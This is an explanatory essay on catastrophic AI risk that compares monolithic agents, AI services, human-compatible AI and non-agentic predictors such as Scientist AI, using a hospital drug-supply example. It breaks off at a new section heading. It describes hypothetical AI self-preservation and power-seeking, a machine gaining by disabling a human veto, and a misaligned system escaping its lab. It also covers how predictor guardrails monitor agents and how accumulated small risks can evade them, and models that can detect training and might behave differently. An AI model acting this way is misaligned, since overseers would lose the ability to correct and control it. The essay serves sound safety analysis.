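# Catastrophic AI risks that remain whichever way advanced AI is built

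## Three ways of building advanced AI and the risks they are meant to avoid

Advanced AI means AI that can match or exceed skilled people at most kinds of mental work. A development paradigm is a broad approach to building it, defined by the kind of system developers build and what they train it to do. Much of the early writing on AI catastrophe assumed a single paradigm, in which one general-purpose machine plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. Other researchers have since proposed alternatives, partly in the hope of avoiding such a catastrophe. The main ones are AI services, human-compatible AI and non-agentic AI.

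A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern itself. Such a loss can occur without any deaths, for example under a dictatorship that can never be removed. A pharmacy error that kills a ward full of patients is terrible but too small to count as catastrophic in this sense. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that likelihood is separate from severity, and that an improbable event can deserve as much worry as a probable one if it is bad enough.

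### The monolithic agent

A monolithic agent is one integrated AI system with general abilities that plans and acts over long periods towards goals of its own. Having a goal means that the system picks actions by how well they serve some outcome, and doesn't imply feelings. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how goal-directed a system is, how intelligent it is, and the range of actions open to it (its affordances). A chess program is highly goal-directed but can only move pieces. A monolithic agent would rank high on all three measures.

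Suppose a hospital puts such a system in charge of its drug supply. The hospital gives it the purchasing accounts, the stock records, the suppliers' addresses and one instruction, which is to keep shortages as close to zero as possible. The system then forecasts, negotiates and reorders for years, revising its plans as it goes.

The classic fear starts from what an instruction leaves out. If a hospital's AI system is told to prevent drug shortages and nobody mentions that neighbouring hospitals need drugs too, buying up the region's stock counts as success. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an extreme version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run drug trials. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012)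 argues that greater intelligence would not correct the goal, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But an intelligent agent with nearly any long-term goal would have reason to stay in operation, keep its goal unaltered, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, building on Stephen Omohundro's earlier papers about the "basic drives" of AI systems. The hospital's system, for example, cannot prevent shortages if someone has switched it off, so plans in which it stays on score better. Bostrom's own example is an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to take unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself, and human beings are both a possible threat and a physical resource.

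*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes most of these means as power-seeking. For most of its history the argument was a thought experiment, but laboratories have now run controlled experiments on language-model agents with access to files, email and programming tools. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews these experiments.

How strong the argument is matters a good deal for the choice of paradigm, because the danger of monolithic agents is exactly what a change of paradigm would remove. If that danger is small, there is less to gain. Thorstad thinks the argument runs together three claims of very different strength:

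- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity.

Only the last of these leads to a catastrophe, and the usual reasoning mostly supports the first. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He put the cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was old by 2026, and it declined to infect anyone. This is weak evidence, since a sensible answer in a chat reveals little about how a far more capable system would act if it had real power. The logical point that an agent with a motive for seizing power will not necessarily seize it is harder to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues start from much the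 same uncertainty and conclude that when the likelihood is unknown and the harm could extend to human extinction, developers should not run the experiment before they know how to control the result.

### Services, deference and prediction

**AI services** are many AI systems that each do bounded tasks and together cover everything a general AI could do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the full version, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). CAIS includes services that develop new services, so it can extend to any task without any one component being a general agent. In Drexler's model case, machine translation, a system may draw on broad knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

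Under this paradigm, the hospital runs its drug supply with separate tools. One forecasts next week's demand on each ward, another compares suppliers, and a third drafts orders within a fixed budget. A checking system built by a different team looks for recalled batches and implausible quantities, and a pharmacist approves the result. Once the order has gone out, all these tasks are finished, and no component is scored on the hospital's stock in five years' time.

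Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), compare the two models. A classic agent evaluates actions by a utility function over the whole world, and its default goals are resources and autonomy, whereas a service evaluates them by the objective of its task, and its default goal is to complete that task. Operating indefinitely therefore has no value to a service whose task has a fixed end.

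Even an agent with a small goal can seek unlimited resources. Bostrom noticed that an agent told to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, so long as it faced no penalty for checking. Drexler argues that a service is protected from this because its task has a limited budget and a deadline. Extra time and computing spent on a finished order are then waste, which stronger optimisation removes. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour self-preservation and resource acquisition, but denies that high capability requires such goals. The safety of the services model therefore depends on how people specify tasks, and a carelessly specified task could bring these incentives back.

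**Human-compatible AI** acts in the world, but it is uncertain what people want, learns it from them and defers to them. Russell (2022) proposes it in *If We Succeed* as an alternative to the "standard model" of AI research, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that this model is mistaken. The formal version of his proposal is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both act to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it on what it observes, including the person's commands, choices and inaction.

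One machine could therefore manage the whole of the hospital's supply. It would begin without knowing how the staff weigh cost against waste or safety margins, and it would learn from the orders they change. Suppose it considers swapping a reserve of rarely used antivenom for cheaper common drugs. It gives an 80% chance that the hospital would be better off by 10 units of value and a 20% chance that it would be worse off by 20. The numbers are invented, but they bring out the logic:

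- Making the swap at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Proposing the swap to a pharmacist who can stop it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The human veto is worth 4 units by the machine's own reckoning. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action to the person, then

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0),$$

so a machine that is uncertain about U never does worse, in expectation, by leaving the decision to someone who knows it. This is the reasoning behind the result Russell reports, that such a machine has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off. The inequality assumes that the pharmacist judges correctly. If the pharmacist often makes mistakes the advantage shrinks and can turn negative, and if the machine becomes certain of the answer the advantage disappears. Russell counts human irrationality among the open problems of his approach.

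**Non-agentic AI** explains, predicts or answers questions but does not pursue goals in the world. The leading design is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would not place orders for the hospital. Instead, a pharmacist would ask how likely the surgical ward is to run out of anticoagulant by Friday with each possible supplier, get a probability and an explanation for each, and choose between them.

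It is difficult to keep an AI system from acquiring goals during training. Most language models learn first by imitating human text, which is full of human aims, and then by being rewarded for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes both steps. Its training data separate the record that someone made a claim from the claim itself, so the system learns to explain why people say what they say without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it answers, a condition called consequence invariance. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, compares the result to a scientist who reports the best available theory and has no stake in what follows.

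Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the chance that training goes wrong:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how badly they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could raise that share. The theorem does not guarantee that either number is small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours such errors. Both arguments are plausible but still need testing on a working system.

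If the hospital wants orders to go out automatically, separate code that people can inspect places them. The predictor estimates the harm each order might cause, and the code holds back any order whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. This arrangement already combines a predictor with a system that acts. The AI systems of 2026 mix the paradigms in much the same way, so each description fits some part of a real product better than it fits the whole.

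### Does any step need an agent?

A remaining risk is a catastrophic risk that persists even if developers avoid building monolithic agents, meaning single AIs with goals of their own. One can identify these risks by listing the steps that lead to a harm and checking whether each step requires such an agent. If a step does, and nothing else can take its place, avoiding monolithic agents blocks that route to the harm. If no step does, the risk remains.

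A takeover by AI is the natural first case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known version of the argument, which Thorstad restates as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, meaning ones whose goals match what people intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
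4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The incentives in this list are human ones, and the final claim is a value judgement, but only a system with goals of its own would seek power. A translation service has no goals that power over people would serve, and neither does a predictor that training has never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Avoiding monolithic agents therefore breaks this chain. Human-compatible AI breaks it less securely, because the machine may still be a single general system acting in the world. This works only if the machine continues to try to satisfy people's preferences.

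The test assumes that each design works as described. If a set of services came to act together like one agent, the missing step in the chain would return. Breaking the chain also rules out only one way of reaching the end state. A government or a company could use obedient AI to seek power itself, which is a different chain and needs a separate test.

Misuse is harm that a person or group intends and that an AI system helps them to do. Take a small group that wants to cause a pandemic:

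1. The group decides to kill on a large scale.
2. It gains the use of a capable AI system, by paying for it, stealing it or downloading it.
3. It gets from the system the expertise that it lacks.
4. It produces a pathogen and releases it.
5. Public health measures fail to contain the outbreak.

Every purpose in this chain comes from a person. A service could supply the expertise by completing an ordinary bounded task, and a predictor could supply it by giving an accurate answer. The risk from a deferential machine depends on whose preferences it serves, and someone with bad intentions could build or alter one to serve only their own. The risk therefore remains under all three designs, as their advocates concede. Developers can still add refusals, access controls and monitoring, but these are further safeguards that none of the designs provides by itself.

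### Risks that stay the same, shrink or grow

Passing the test shows that a route to harm is still open, but not how likely anyone is to complete it. The probability of completing the route is the probability of its first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. A new paradigm may leave all these probabilities unchanged, or it may lower one and raise another. A fair comparison between paradigms holds ability constant, because a weak service is safer than a strong agent for reasons unrelated to agency.

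Changing how AI is built leaves a risk the same if it affects none of the factors the risk depends on. If the group trying to cause a pandemic needs only a correct answer to a technical question, a predictor is as useful to it as an equally knowledgeable agent. The change reduces a risk if it removes a necessary step or makes one harder. Takeover by a misaligned agent is the clearest example. The risk of some misuse may also shrink, if attackers who would have handed a long, complicated operation to a single agent must now coordinate the parts themselves.

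Proposals meant to make AI safer can also increase some risks, which is easy to overlook. A component that sees only a small part of a task may be unable to recognise that the whole task is meant to kill people. Drexler expects developers to pool the experience of thousands or millions of deployed systems and send the improved software back to all of them, which would spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. People may also hand more decisions to a system because they have good reason to believe it has no goals of its own.

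Four risks pass the test and remain under every one of the alternatives:

- **Misuse** remains because a system can do exactly what its user asks when the user intends mass harm.
- **Concentration of control** means that a few people or bodies can decide what most AI systems do and who may use them, which could give them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
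- **Common-cause failure** occurs when one fault, attack or outage makes several supposedly separate systems fail together, as when every hospital's ordering service depends on the same underlying model.
- **Gradual disempowerment** is a structural risk, one that comes from incentives and from how systems fit together, with no malicious user and no faulty system: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as AI takes over their roles.

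## The case that changing the kind of system removes most of the danger

Researchers who propose these alternatives think that switching to a different kind of AI would remove most of the danger, although they do not expect any of the alternatives to stop a terrorist or a dictator. The outcome they fear most is AI systems permanently taking control from humanity, which requires a kind of system that people can choose not to build.

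The case also depends on the alternatives to agents being useful. Companies would build agents whatever the risk if no other kind of AI could speed up medicine or run supply chains. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that Bengio, when he launched LawZero in June 2025, called the choice between safety and these benefits a false one and argued that AI can advance science without the power to act independently.

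### Tasks with a budget and an end

Drexler uses a premise of the classic argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If high intelligence can go with almost any goal, as Bostrom held, then a very intelligent system can have a small one, such as translating a document by noon. People tend to expect any intelligent system to seek survival and power, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* traces this expectation to biology. Every intelligence that people knew before AI had evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so a model can be very good at reasoning about survival without its behaviour being organised around its own survival.

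A computing budget changes what counts as success, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the hospital's developers score its order-drafting service on the quality of each draft, out of 100, and subtract 2 points for every hour of computing. One hour produces a draft of quality 90, two hours 94 and three hours 95. The net scores are 88, 90 and 89, so the best plan is to stop after two hours. Taking over a data centre to get a thousand more hours could add at most 6 points for quality and would subtract 2,000. A monolithic agent told never to run out of any drug has no such penalty for each extra warehouse. The protection depends on counting all the computing used, since the service could still raise its score with any that went uncounted.

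In the classic scenario, the agent also rewrites itself, so people are soon running a system they haven't tested. Drexler separates development from use. For example, developers train a translation system with the help of AI services, test it and release a fixed version. The translator doesn't need to contain the machinery for making translators. The developers then use reports from the copies in use to build the next version, and test that too. Developing a translator is also a bounded task, which ends when the new version is ready.

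This separation matters most for the fear of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Drexler accepts that this could happen, because AI can take over the tasks of AI research one after another and so speed up the research. But in his account, the improvement happens in a research process made of many tools, and a self-modifying agent would not make it any faster. Algorithms and training methods improve quickly within that process, while the products that act in the world stay outside it and go through ordinary testing.

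Eric Drexler also thinks that building AI as a general agent adds nothing to the range of what AI can do. The "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services means the same as the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so some combination of services could do anything useful that a general agent could. If that is right, there is little incentive to build agents. If somebody built one anyway, equally capable services would already exist, including security services able to contain it. This is probably the most ambitious part of the case, because it would make the world safer even if some people kept building agents.

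Large projects need planning over years, which sounds like a job for an agent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers with the way human institutions already work. Suppose a health ministry wants to secure the drug supply of a whole country against the next pandemic:

1. Several AI models compete to propose plans.
2. Other models compete to find the flaws in those plans.
3. Officials compare the surviving plans, with AI advice on the trade-offs, and choose one.
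4. Specialised systems carry out its parts, each with a set authority and budget.
5. Monitoring systems report problems, and the officials revise the plan.

No component has the whole project as its goal. Officials can reject a plan without thwarting any goal of the model that produced it, and because the plan includes steps for revising it, no system has a reason to resist revision. Drexler compares this to spaceflight, where a spacecraft reaches the Moon even though nobody understands every part of it. The arrangement is also meant to work when some components are untrustworthy, because rivals or critics are assigned to expose bad proposals. That requires the critics to fail independently of the planners and not collude with them, which Drexler thinks adversarial roles can ensure.

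His evidence is mainly the direction of the industry. He points out that leading AI products now combine several models and tools, and that the workflows companies call "agentic" mostly organise bounded tasks. This is true of many products, but the same models and tools can pursue an open-ended goal for months if their owner sets one, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that services would stay bounded for long.

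### A machine that gains from being stopped

Russell's proposal changes what a machine is trying to do but lets it keep broad abilities and a broad role. His lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the change with a robot that fetches coffee. If fetching coffee is its fixed goal, the robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it would fail if switched off. If the robot is uncertain what people want, someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and avoiding that is part of its goal.

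To measure the difference in the antivenom example, suppose two equally capable machines both put the average value of the swap at 4 units and the chance that the pharmacist will stop it at 20%. The first has a fixed objective under which the swap is worth exactly 4. It expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 if it leaves the pharmacist's veto in place and 4 if it disables the veto, so it gains 0.8 by disabling it. The second is Russell's machine, for which the swap might be worth 10 or −20. It expects 8 with the veto in place and 4 without it, so it loses 4 by disabling it. The second machine does better with the veto because the pharmacist's decision contains information about what the swap is worth. The first machine cannot use that information because its objective already fixes the value.

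Real pharmacists make mistakes. Suppose this one decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the swap is good or bad. Proposing the swap is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20e = 8 - 12e,$$

which beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. The limit gets tighter as the machine becomes more confident:

| Machine's confidence that the swap helps | Gain from deferring to a pharmacist who never errs | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
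|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 units | 33% |
| 90% | 2 units | 18% |
| 99% | 0.2 units | 2% |

The machine therefore defers less as it learns more. This does no harm if what it has learned is correct. But a machine that is 99% confident and mistaken has reason to override a pharmacist who errs one time in twenty. Russell's guarantee that a machine solving an assistance game will not leave people worse off in expectation holds only under assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs. One assumption concerns what statisticians call support, the set of possibilities given any probability at all. If the machine began by giving zero probability to the idea that antivenom matters, no amount of evidence would teach it otherwise.

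Two further results support the case. A machine in this position will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know, so it would leave alone a store of drugs whose purpose was unclear. Even if it knows nothing about people's preferences, it will favour actions that give them more choices. But Russell also lists problems he has not solved. People's preferences conflict, and some are evil. Preferences also change, so a machine might satisfy people more easily by gradually altering what they want. His slides describe a simple version of this in social media, where software that maximises clicks can succeed by making its users more predictable.

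If Russell is right, his design would make machines safer as they become more capable, rather than only postponing the danger. When a machine has a fixed objective that leaves something out, it does more damage as it becomes more capable, because it finds more extreme ways to meet the objective. A more capable machine built to Russell's design would instead be better at working out what people want.

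### Prediction without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power makes agents more dangerous but would bring their proposed Scientist AI closer to the single correct set of probabilities that its training aims at. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency has three ingredients (intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of available actions) and that taking away any one of them removes much of the risk. Their design keeps intelligence high and cuts back the other two.

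Goals could get into such a system from its starting state, its data or its training. The starting state is the easiest to deal with because developers begin with a random network, which is very unlikely to make the many coordinated choices needed to hold a steady goal in a complicated world. To keep goals from getting in through the data, developers would separate each claim from the record that someone made it. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat" would teach an imitating model to repeat it, but would teach the predictor only about the people who write such things.

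Training is the difficult part. The rule against rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers covers more than direct rewards. Developers also may not pick among saved versions of the system by how well each did after release, since that would favour versions whose answers steered events. What happens after release can enter only a later dataset, for a new training run. The formal condition, in the 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues, is a symmetry:

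$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q).$$

Here *Q* is a predictor, *J* is the score that training is meant to improve, and σ is any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given everything known so far, exchanging them must not change the score. A training process that favoured one of them would break this symmetry. The ideal predictor, which reports exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports, provably satisfies this condition. However, the condition does not constrain anything that the past already settles, and outsiders would find it very hard to check by observing a finished system.

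Forecasts can also change what they forecast. If the system announces a 90% chance that the surgical ward will run out of anticoagulant, the pharmacist orders more and the ward does not run out. A predictor rewarded for being right might favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposed remedy is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a shortage would be if the system answered 90%, 40% or 10%. Suppose the replies are 5%, 40% and 70%. Only 40% matches the chance of a shortage once the system has given that answer, so separate code that people can inspect selects it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

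A predictor alone cannot come up with a new drug or a proof, so the 2026 design adds a generator that suggests hypotheses and arguments. The predictor then estimates how likely each is to be true. Only the predictor has to be neutral. A misleading argument from the generator does no damage if the predictor gives it a low probability, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

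To illustrate how unlikely a predictor is to do serious harm by accident, Bengio and colleagues imagine one supervising a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users would take about 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. The figure should not reassure anyone much, because errors often share a cause. A predictor with one blind spot about emotional dependence could make thousands of these errors.

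#### Checking agents

The guardrail that screens the hospital's orders could also supervise agents that other companies build. It compares the predictor's estimates of the chance of a specified harm *H* with the proposed action and without it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{action}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{no action}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

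If Δ reaches a threshold set in advance, the guardrail blocks the action. Suppose an unusual chemical purchase raises the chance of a mass poisoning from one in a million to one in 100,000. The odds are ten times higher and Δ is about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the purchase even though the harm remains unlikely.

Many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. Fifty actions that each raise the log-odds of disaster by 0.1 would all pass, but if their effects add, together they multiply the odds by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and their theorem adds the assumption that the whole sequence stays within a safe limit. They also assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which fails when the blocked action is an urgent drug order.

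The predictor also has to understand what the agent is doing. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This makes the approach expensive, because the guardrail needs resources comparable to those of the leading laboratories and has to keep pace with them.

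#### What LawZero has built so far

During 2026 LawZero turned a broad proposal into a specified design. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues appeared in March and the formal safety case in July. Later in July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip company NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale. The safety case specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and its accuracy results hold only as data and computing grow without limit. The case for Scientist AI so far rests on arguments about its design, because there is no record of a full system at work.

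An experiment LawZero ran on existing language models gives some support to its aim of keeping goals out of a system from the beginning, rather than hoping to catch hidden ones in tests. LawZero's *Research* page describes how the team disturbed a model's internal activity while the model read one particular sentence, either by blanking out some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or by adding random noise. The team then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. A model that can detect signs of training could in principle behave well during training and differently afterwards, though the experiment did not show any model doing so.

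### Keeping AI a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the broadest version of the case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He would prohibit only systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability, all at or above the human level, and he doesn't favour any one architecture. Everything else counts as tool AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and would need careful management.

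A tool must also remain under human control, which for Aguirre involves two requirements. People must make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers in other safety-critical industries already do. He hopes that some properties, such as a working off-switch, will eventually be proven mathematically.

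Aguirre argues that changing the kind of system would sacrifice surprisingly little. The world already has nuclear physicists, so it needs AI that helps them more than it needs an artificial physicist, and the same is true in medicine. He acknowledges that delaying some cures would be a real loss. But people could still build the more powerful systems once they know how to make them safe, and rushing might leave them no second chance. He adds that several tools can be combined into a system that is general and highly capable even though no single tool is, and cites Drexler's services as an example.

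Unlike Drexler, Aguirre does not expect the market to favour the safer path, and he wants limits on computing power to enforce it. He admits in a note that the line is hard to maintain, because pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others. He considers the tools themselves "probably, in principle" manageable, as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems at the time he wrote, when GPT-4 was still a natural point of comparison. Models have become far more capable since, so by his own condition the claim that people can manage today's tools needs a new argument.

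### What the advocates concede

Chapter 14 of Drexler's report, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", covers the dangers of his own proposal. He first argues that continued automation leads to a growing stock of services instead of a self-improving agent, which changes both the main risks and the remedies. Those services could also reduce the danger from agents by making agents less worth building and by supplying tools, such as models that predict what people would object to, for designing, analysing and monitoring them.

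Services that can develop any kind of software can also develop a general, self-modifying agent. Later in the chapter, Drexler says that such an agent could be an existential risk if people failed to direct or constrain it. Elsewhere in the report, he says that someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. This weakens his argument about incentives. Even if agents offer most users nothing extra, a single user who wants an agent for its own sake could still build one, and the services make that easier.

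He discusses misuse only briefly, saying that services can be used for good or bad ends and that better services would help bad actors in ways nobody has yet imagined. He adds that AI could help detect such people and defend against them, and calls for work on new policies. He does not argue that defence will win, leaving open how large this risk is.

Drexler's next two items involve no malice. One person's service can threaten another person's job, privacy, business or military security, and because both sides may have legitimate interests, the remedy is political. Other services harm the people who welcome them. His examples are addictive games, comfortable filter bubbles and messages that developers optimise for appeal without regard to truth, and he says the problems they raise may be intractable. Bounding the task does not prevent this kind of harm, because a service can cause it by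 perfectly completing a task that has a budget and an end, such as "Keep this user watching for another ten minutes".

Finally, he warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without being designed to. There is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he asks for further study of the conditions that keep services from becoming agents. He thinks it possible or even likely that people will deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and says these pose "particularly difficult problems".

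Drexler concludes in the preface to his report that the problems of what AI systems might choose to do are "relatively tractable", and that this shifts attention to what humans might choose to do with their capabilities. This is a claim about where the difficulty lies, and he does not estimate how much of the danger moves with it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the same division and lists human misuse among the real risks that engineering and governance have to handle.

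On the summary slide of his lecture, Russell calls the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". In his essay, he argues that even if researchers overcame every technical obstacle, humanity would "not necessarily" be safe, because a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world could remove the safeguards and release a badly designed system. He compares this to malicious software, which decades of effort have not eliminated. The comparison raises a serious problem for his proposal, since the benefit of deferential machines depends on nearly everyone using them. He also thinks that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI, and that people may gradually hand over the running of their civilisation to machines and lose the ability to take it back.

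The main concession about Scientist AI is that it takes only a few steps to turn a predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could ask the system what to do to reach a goal, such as building a new weapon, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program can run this loop without a person. The predictor stays honest throughout, but together with the program it pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues conclude that preventing misuse will take technical guardrails, security around the system, and law.

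Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated, but they are optimistic about a public version with two limits. Users could ask only factual questions, and could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would screen out those questions and any others likely to cause serious harm. The screening would probably have to catch most of the dangerous requests, because someone can ask which reaction produces a compound without mentioning a chemist.

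The July safety case by Bengio and colleagues has a narrower scope. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, attempts to trick the system, agents built on top of it and groups of interacting predictors. Its examples of harms to guard against include the concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, so a guardrail could in principle block steps towards a seizure of power. But the designers define harm and set the threshold. If they, or a government that controls them, are seeking power, they can leave that harm out of the definition.

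Bengio says much the same in public. In a Fortune interview covered by Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he was newly optimistic about a technical solution but warned that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and also needs strong governance. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he turned to safety research because intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they belong to people or to the AI itself; Scientist AI addresses the latter.

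In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre gives the longest list of dangers that would remain if only AI tools were built. A person who wants chemical weapons now needs money and a team of chemists willing to break the law, and a capable, obedient tool could replace the team. Tools can also impersonate people on a large scale, displace workers and manipulate each user individually. Aguirre's first step against concentration of power is to close off the most advanced systems, which could replace whole groups of people, but a few companies or governments could still control the remaining tools. Publishing the models for anyone to run would spread that control, but it would also let anyone strip out the safeguards. He proposes publicly owned AI, payment for the people whose data trains it, and assistants with a legal duty to their users, and he expects those who already hold power to resist.

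## The case that most of the danger lies in how people use and organise AI

Other researchers think that the problems Drexler, Russell and Bengio leave unsolved, such as misuse and concentrated power, make up most of the danger. No single writer states their argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Very capable AI is dangerous because of what it makes possible, whoever or whatever directs it.
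2. Several routes lead from those capabilities to catastrophe, and most of them need no system with goals of its own.
3. Changing the development paradigm closes only the routes that do need such a system.
4. The routes left open carry most of the danger.
5. So changing the paradigm leaves most of the danger in place.

The advocates' concessions largely support the first three claims, but the claim about where most of the danger lies is much harder to defend.

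### Who could have prevented the harm?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, divides AI risks into misuse, accident and structure. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, usually with malice. In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended but that its developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, somebody close to the harm could have averted it with better motives, more care or more skill, whereas structural risks involve no such person. Dafoe compares them to the effects of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change, although it is hard to blame any one individual or group for these.

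Takeover by a monolithic agent counts as an accident in this scheme, since its developers wanted something else. Changing the paradigm can therefore prevent one sort of accident while leaving structural risks untouched. For example, countries deter nuclear attack by hiding missile submarines at sea, so that they can strike back even after a surprise attack. If AI made undersea sensor data much easier to interpret, each side might fear losing its submarines and be quicker to launch in a crisis. Interpreting a batch of sonar recordings is a bounded task of the kind that Drexler's services would perform.

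Researchers at Google DeepMind, Dafoe among them, use four categories. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, split accidents according to what the system knows. If it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, they call this misalignment, and they interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has instilled. If the system has no idea that its outputs will do harm, they call it a mistake. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treat accidents and competitive races as "amplifiers" that make every other risk worse. The three schemes sort the same cases as follows:

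| Case | Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker gets an AI system's help to attack a power grid | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| A system gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Accident | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| A system overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs repair | Accident | Mistake | Accident, as an amplifier |
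| Competing firms hand work to AI until people have little economic influence | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

Real cases often fall into more than one category. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

Shah and colleagues' safety plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary testing has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because they regard them as a much bigger category, in which each risk may need its own solution and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone. A leading laboratory's technical plan thus leaves a large category of risk to other people, which supports the view that safer systems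 are not enough but does not show how dangerous those risks are.

One serious risk also falls outside the four categories. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company used its obedient systems to seize power, that would be neither misuse by this definition nor misalignment. It would not be a structural risk either, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Dafoe's broader definition of misuse does cover the case. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but this omission is important for anyone worried about concentrated control.

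### Five routes to catastrophe

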